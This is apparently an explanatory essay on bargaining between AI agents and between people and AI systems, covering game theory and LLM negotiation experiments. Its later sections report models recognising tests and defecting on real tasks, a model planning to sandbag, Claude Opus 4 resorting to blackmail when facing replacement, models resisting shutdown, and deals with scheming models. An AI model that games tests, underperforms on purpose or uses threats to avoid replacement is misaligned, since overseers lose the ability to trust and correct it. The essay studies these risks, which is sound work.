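3. Together, these give x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B), and the agents agree in the first round.

If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 53 percent. If B's falls to 0.4 while A's stays at 0.9, A gets 94 percent when it proposes and 84 percent when B does. The more patient agent gets more because it loses less from delay.

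In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied bargaining in which neither agent knows whether the other is obstinate. An obstinate agent demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Each agent has a small chance of being obstinate, and a flexible agent can pretend to be. Suppose agents A and B are equally patient and both demand 60 percent, but A is obstinate with probability 10 percent and B with probability 1 percent.

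1. Each flexible agent gives in at a steady rate, just often enough to keep its partner willing to wait. The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate, and this probability grows equally fast for both.
2. Both probabilities must reach 100 percent at the same moment, because a flexible agent would not go on waiting for a partner that it knew would never give in.
3. B starts ten times lower, so it has to catch up at once. It gives in immediately with probability 90 percent. If it doesn't, the chance that it is obstinate jumps from 1 to 10 percent.

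When A is flexible, it therefore gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 percent on average, while a flexible B gets 40 percent. A gains 18 points from a slightly better reputation for stubbornness.

In these models, two agents that differ only in computational power should split the gain about evenly. More power could still help indirectly. A stronger agent may find other trading partners, which improves its outside option, or its owner may be able to afford more rounds of bargaining. A reputation for stubbornness may favour the weaker agent, because a partner will find it easier to believe that a simple program cannot adapt.

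The stronger agent may also predict its partner better. But a seller that knows the buyer would pay $2 gains from that knowledge only if it can convincingly refuse to accept less. Otherwise the buyer can hold out for $1.50 as before.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

In the experiments that follow, the stronger agent is a more capable language model. It usually has more computing power than its partner, but it was also trained differently. No agent could run a copy of its partner, so each had to predict the other from offers, messages and whatever the researchers told it.

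In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini negotiate supply contracts. The seller pays $30 to produce each unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The agents alternate offers and messages for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. The best contract would earn them about $1,560 in total on average.

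All 480 negotiations between the two models ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini earned only $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu also paired each model with itself. The table gives the buyer's share of the profit:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

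Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 raises a side's share in every case, by between 2.7 and 14.4 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded without consulting the employee. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

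People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

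In September, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) ran a more controlled market, in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. The market's main weakness was that the agents knew little about the employees' tastes after a five-minute chat.

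Among older models, weaker agents lost more as sellers than as buyers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had models negotiate over products such as cars, electronics and houses, and compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and three weaker models. Weaker sellers accepted prices 7 to 14 percent lower than DeepSeek-R1 did as a seller, while weaker buyers paid only 1 to 2 percent more than it did as a buyer.

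### Patience, outside options and limits

Liang and Xu could compare the effects of ability and patience because they told both agents each side's discount factor. In the mixed pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67 percent when its discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and about 26 percent when these were reversed. This difference of about 40 points compares with 17 points between the two mixed pairings. A patient weaker model would therefore probably do better than an impatient stronger one.

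The models still responded less to patience than they would in equilibrium. Across all nine models in the study, each paired with itself, patient buyers got a 71 percent share and impatient buyers got 40 percent. The equilibrium shares for this game are about 91 and 13 percent.

An AI agent's owner can partly set its patience by giving it a discount factor that differs from the owner's own. Liang and Xu found that when the seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for their owner if told it was 0.9. The owner of a weaker agent can use this tactic as easily as anyone else, at least while the other side believes the figure. But when the buyer's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better if told a lower number, which the simple alternating-offers model does not predict.

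Some models barely react to bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate with itself over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. The researchers varied the two sides' outside options and time pressure in six scenarios. When the prompt also described the house and its surroundings, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios and GPT-4.1-nano's was always at least $233,800, whichever side had the advantage.

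These results may differ from Liang and Xu's because most of the models in the later study were more capable. Liang and Xu also gave patience as a number in an explicit payoff formula, which is easier to act on than a description of time pressure.

A strict limit can work as a partial commitment. Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer one of five budgets and told it to get the lowest price it could. Buyers with the smallest budgets negotiated discounts nearly 9 percentage points larger than buyers with the largest budgets did. Buyers with money to spare tended to accept any price within their budget. The owner of a weaker agent might therefore gain by setting a low limit, though a limit below the seller's cost rules out any deal a competent seller could accept.

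Telling an agent to be tough seems to achieve less. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively. These agents asked for more because their owners had named higher prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction had no significant effect on what they earned, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Abreu and Gul's prediction remains largely untested with language models. Agents in these experiments could not prove that they would never give in, and they had no record of past negotiations to support such a claim. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about commitment races or extortion, where a partner must believe that an agent will not back down.

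### Prediction, tactics and mistakes

If better prediction explained the stronger models' gains, agents that knew more about their partner would do better. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with negotiations over a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty. Both agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, but in some negotiations one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of informed and uninformed agents.

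The informed agents identified their partner's priorities early in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller gave the buyer more of what it wanted without reliably asking for something in return. The final terms depended far more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the agents valued. Making each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

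Miceli-Barone and colleagues found an even clearer reversal. A buyer and a seller, both run by the same model, made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. Sometimes one agent knew both sides' limits while the other knew only its own limit and the range in which its partner's lay. In bargaining theory, the informed agent usually gets most of the gain. Instead, the uninformed agent got more with all five models:

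| Model on both sides | Share of an uninformed buyer | Share of an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The uninformed agent opened with an offer beyond its partner's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, compared with only 5 to 7 percent when both agents knew everything. The informed agent made softer opening offers and conceded more, as if knowing that a deal was possible made it more willing to settle. It also tended to mislead its partner about its own limit, but this did not make up for its soft offers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's ignorance to a commitment. The informed agent is in much the same position as the agent in the number-writing game that foresees a 9 and writes 1.

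These two experiments suggest that stronger models' advantage does not come from prediction, but both used the same model on each side. A strong model might make better use of information against a weak one. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports a contrary case, in which a supplier agent exploited its knowledge of the most a purchaser would pay.

The evidence for better tactics is stronger. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. The model that got the largest share of the gains also closed the most deals. It opened far from its limit and then made measured concessions. The most accommodating buyer, which gave way quickly, got the smallest share and closed the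 fewest deals.

GPT-5.2 also gained by holding out. As a seller, it took 2.46 rounds on average to reach a deal with GPT-5-mini, compared with 2.03 when the roles were reversed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra delay lowers the value of a deal by less than 5 percent, while GPT-5.2's profit was 37 percent higher.

General ability does not guarantee good tactics. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the gain and ended up with 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max tended to respond with offers slightly above its costs and kept only 27 percent as a seller. In separate tests where each model bargained with itself, the differences between the three companies' models persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so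 persuasive language alone does not explain those differences.

In Project Deal, part of Opus's advantage came from finding a better outside option. An Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and lowered the price to $35 when a buyer bargained.

Longer reasoning alone may not change the split. When Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before each move, more reasoning led to faster agreement but had no statistically significant effect on the buyer's share. Both sides appear to have used the same setting each time, so the experiment does not test an agent with a lot of computing time against one with little.

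Outright mistakes matter mainly with weak models. When Liang and Xu tested each model against itself, the weakest of each company's three models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle models, which include GPT-5-mini, and zero for the strongest. These errors are therefore too rare to explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8 percent as a seller. Some buyers there revealed their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price.

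But it is hard to separate good tactics from a partner's mistakes. An extreme opening offer is not binding, and in the alternating-offers model a partner would reject it and propose the equilibrium split. The tactic works on language models because the first number influences them. A weaker agent that ignored opening offers would probably remove much of the stronger agent's advantage without getting any better at prediction.

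Training can teach smaller models these tactics. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Further training by reinforcement learning against a stronger model restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in their share.

### Whether both sides gain

When both models are competent, the weaker one usually still benefits from the deal. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got about 35 percent of the profit, and it would have got nothing without an agreement. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, agents broke their own price limits in fewer than 1 percent of negotiations where a good deal was possible. When no good deal was possible, a seller run by GPT-4.1 still agreed to sell at a loss in 2.3 percent of cases.

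The weaker side also completes fewer deals. In Project Deal, an Opus agent completed two more trades than a weaker agent. Those trades presumably benefited its partners too, so a weak agent can reduce the total gain as well as its owner's share.

Training an agent purely for profit can make its deals harmful to the other side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to maximise its own profit, then had it negotiate with an untrained copy. With one of two training methods, the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the goods were worth to the buyer. The trained seller also became less honest, although the training did not reward deception. When the researchers trained a single model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals. In negotiations where one side knew more than the other, the two sides' combined gain fell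 by up to 14 percent of the total available.

Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that calculates the profit from a contract before an agent may accept it. The check takes very little computing power, so even a weak agent's owner can add it, and the other party cannot persuade the agent to skip it. In the test with the trained seller, a check that rejected any price above the buyer's limit would have prevented the buyer's losses, but it would not have stopped the seller from taking nearly all of the gain.

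## Bargaining between people and AI systems more capable than they are

Unlike the agents in the negotiation experiments, developers have the program of the model they deal with, so they can run thousands of copies and put each one in the same situation with one detail changed. A model may think much faster than a person and have been trained on a great deal of text about people, but it can predict only roughly what a particular person will do, and it cannot copy that person or erase their memory to try a different offer.

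### Who can simulate whom

In Alice's trust game, the developer is the simulator and the model is the simulated agent, even if the model has far more computing power than any person. The developer also supplies the random numbers the model uses to choose its words, so in principle the developer can predict which option the model will choose as well as the probability of each option.

A model gains less from being simulated than Bobble did from sharing its code, since the model's developer can do more than accept or refuse. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that current law treats an AI system as property, which its owner may copy, restrict, modify or delete at will. If simulation showed that a model would insist on a large share of some gain, its owner could retrain it to ask for less, so the model would not be in the same position as the person who writes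 9 in the number-writing game. The owner could also offer copies of the model slightly different terms until it found the least the model would accept.

This advantage belongs to whoever holds the program. An ordinary user of a commercial model can restart a conversation but cannot inspect or retrain the model. People can also lose their own protection against simulation by letting an AI agent bargain for them, because they become as predictable as that agent, at least to a partner with a copy of it. A developer would lose much of its advantage over a model that ran on computers the developer didn't control. More immediately, simulation is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in reality.

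### Models that recognise a test

Kovařík and colleagues also consider what happens when their coding assistant can tell tests from real tasks. Suppose the evaluators think the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and assume that a misaligned one would write flawed code in 1 percent of all tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test will pass them all, so passing leaves the odds unchanged.

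In a case between these two, most tasks give no clue about whether they are tests, but some real tasks contain something that would never appear in a test. A misaligned assistant can safely defect when it sees such a clue. If it values only the flaws it introduces, and more than about one real task in 1,001 contains a clue, its best strategy is to behave well in all other tasks. With clues in 1 percent of 10,000 real tasks, it passes every test and introduces about 100 flaws, compared with about ten when it gets no clues. More tests would not help, because they would increase its incentive to wait for a clue.

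The opposite case, in which a misaligned assistant can often recognise tests but can rarely tell that a task is real, is less dangerous. The assistant will tend to defect when it sees no clue either way, so a sufficiently realistic test can catch it. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that evaluators should allow for strategic behaviour unless they have good evidence that a system is incapable of it. A system can behave this way without being conscious or intending to deceive. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions only during them.

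Language models already recognise some tests. In an example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

More recent measurements come mostly from Anthropic. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's internal activity suggested that it considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

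RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found signs that Claude believed it was in a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1 percent of real sessions. These figures resemble the less dangerous case. If half of a model's tasks were tests, and it suspected a test at these rates, a task it didn't suspect would still have about a 43 percent chance of being a test.

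Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Anthropic found that it had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, cites similar findings by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that adding or removing sentences about being tested in models' written reasoning had limited effect. Even so, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the model often recognised these scenarios as tests, so its behaviour in them might not be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

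Tests can still reveal problems. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### The case for enforceable rights

Salib and Goldstein ask what would happen if developers created AI systems with goals of their own that were roughly as capable as people. They treat people and AI as two players. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other from pursuing its goals, so it includes shutting a model down or retraining it. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first:

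| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An owner and an AI model that shares only some of the owner's goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. The owner has good reason to replace the model, and a model that foresees this has good reason to resist. Threatening the model with punishment does little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

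One response would be to forbid owners from deleting or retraining such models. People could still use an AI for their own purposes, but would have to treat it better. Suppose this raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to attacking, which would give it 1,000, and people would prefer using the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

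Salib and Goldstein find this arrangement fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. Every point the AI gains is a point people lose, so the AI has reason to expect that people will eventually withdraw its protection.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep to a trade, and 1 if there is no trade. A side that cheats gets 5 without courts, but only 2 with them, because it has to pay damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner of a war would leave nobody to enforce it, but courts can enforce small trades. After 1,667 such trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could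 have gained from a successful attack.

This depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if each trade counts less than 0.9994 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. It must also not be known in advance which trade will be the last. Otherwise neither side would cooperate on that trade or, in turn, on any of the trades before it.

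Mutual attack remains an equilibrium too, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a side that trades with an attacker gets nothing. With their payoffs, and without discounting, each side needs the following confidence in the other before trading is the better choice:

| Number of trades expected | Value to each side | Necessary confidence that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
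| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 17% |

Legal rights could raise this confidence by signalling that people intend to trade. As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in that conflict could copy, retrain or delete the other, whereas people can do this to AI systems.

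### Deals with models that may be misaligned

Legal rights for AI would require new legislation, but a single company could begin making the deals with AI models that Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes. The paper concerns models that secretly pursue goals of their own but have no more than a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting control over the future. Such a model expects a more capable one, probably with different goals, to replace it soon. It can negotiate with people but not with its successor, which doesn't exist yet.

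The model could offer evidence of its misalignment, stop undermining safety research, or help make later models safe. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that promotes the model's interests.

The proposal has no payoff table, but a simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose a model values future resources in proportion to their amount and has a 1 percent chance of controlling all of them if it refuses to deal. It should then accept a promise of 2 percent of those resources if it thinks people are more than 50 percent likely to keep the promise. If it thinks they are only 10 percent likely to do so, it needs a promise of more than 10 percent. Redwood Research notes that a higher offer can make up for some doubt, but that too high an offer is harder to believe. A model that wants something requiring fewer resources, such as its own well-being or better treatment of animals,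 would need to be promised much less.

People gain if the deal lowers their risk of losing control to a later model by more than the share they give away. Both sides can therefore benefit, as long as the model believes the promise.

### Why a model might doubt a promise

Unlike Alice, a model cannot simulate the party that makes it an offer. It also cannot sue, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that no law forbids people to defraud it. The developer chooses what the model sees and can train it on false information. By default, the model also forgets the negotiation, while the developer keeps what it learnt.

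Developers' own tests make this worse. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden argues that a model would reasonably distrust an offer because researchers so often present models with invented situations. A model that admits to being misaligned in return for payment might find that the offer was only an experiment. He suggests three policies:

- Researchers don't use fake versions of the kinds of deals that they may one day want to make in earnest.
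- The company reserves a particular string of text for statements that are true, and stops users from entering it.
- The company compensates models that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if someone deceived them.

A model that will be compensated for helping doesn't have to work out whether it is in an experiment. If it loses 2 units by helping and people gain 10, the company later gives it more than 2 units and at most 10. Finnveden proposes that companies save their models and records so that future investigators can calculate what the companies owe the models.

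Forethought turns these ideas into a draft policy for an unnamed company. Only designated administrators may use the "honesty tags" that mark true statements. The company would log each use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. The draft has exceptions, including one for models that must withstand every possible kind of deception. The company would train these models not to rely on the tags.

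A model could still suspect that the policy itself was part of an experiment. Finnveden hopes that extensive public discussion would be hard to fake and would reach future models through their training data. Tests are less informative when a model is good at telling real situations from invented ones, but such a model would then be more likely to believe a real offer, and the company would have more reason to make its offers real.

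Redwood Research also proposes involving a third party, a foundation whose trustees would have a legal duty to represent the model, so that the model would depend less on the company's good faith. The trustees could hold most of the money until better tools let investigators check whether the model kept its side of the deal. This would work only for models that would accept delayed payment. The company could pay other models immediately for improvements it can verify right away, which would also build a record of kept promises.

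### What developers have promised and done

People have only a short record of keeping promises to AI systems. Finnveden describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment. The main promises were kept, but the original prompt contained false statements about Anthropic's training, and Claude learnt the full situation only after asking for more information. Finnveden contrasts this with an earlier experiment, in research on "sleeper agents", where researchers made a similar offer and did not follow through even when the model confessed.

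In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model in significant use for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. The blogger thezvi, writing in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had seen no other lab go this far.

In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that paying users can still use the model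 and that it has a weekly essay newsletter.

These measures make retirement less final, which may give a model less reason to resist it. But the measures are closer to the protection from deletion that Salib and Goldstein find fragile than to the contracts that Salib and Goldstein recommend. A model cannot enforce the measures, and the promise to keep its weights does not entitle it to run.

### What people can offer a much stronger agent

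Salib and Goldstein don't expect trade to restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss or risk. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to trade. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either to earn $1,000 from research or to do a repair that a person could do. If it can't get more computing time, it gains by paying the person anything less than $1,000 for the repair, even if the person works more slowly. But if it can rent another hour for $2, it will pay at most $2. Trade also fails if supporting people uses energy that is worth more to the AI than their work.

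People may refuse bad terms even when refusing leaves them worse off, as students did when they played against extortionate programs. Refusing gives a stronger agent a reason to offer better terms only if that agent wants the trade.

An AI that expects to grow stronger may also cooperate only until it can demand more. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. If people would instead win with 90 percent probability today but only 10 percent later, they can expect 72 percent from fighting now. Later, the AI will accept no less than 72 percent, leaving people with at most 28 percent. If we ignore what people earn in the meantime, they gain by keeping the peace only if trade makes total resources at least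 2.6 times as large. If the AI can push them down to the 8 percent they would then expect from fighting, resources have to become nine times as large.

Redwood Research avoids part of this problem by focusing on models that expect to be replaced, because such a model gains little by waiting unless its successor shares its goals. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that the opportunity for deals may be brief. If AI improves very quickly, a company may go almost directly from models it can control without a deal to models that want more than it can offer. A company also has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future resources. Finnveden doubts that deals would help much against an AI that is very likely to win. No company could fully compensate an AI for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking control.

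The model's promises are hard to verify too. People can check whether it has revealed a security flaw, but it may take years to find out whether it has stopped sabotaging research. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon.

If companies pay models to stop causing harm, a model may cause harm, or pretend to be misaligned, in order to be paid. Some models already make threats in tests. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of cases when it believed that another model was about to replace it. Paying a model for evidence or useful work carries less of this risk than paying it to stop sabotage, but the model could still withhold work it would otherwise have done for free.

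Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every widely used model, however the model behaves, so the promise does not reward threats. But a company that gives models what they want unconditionally has less left to offer them in a deal.
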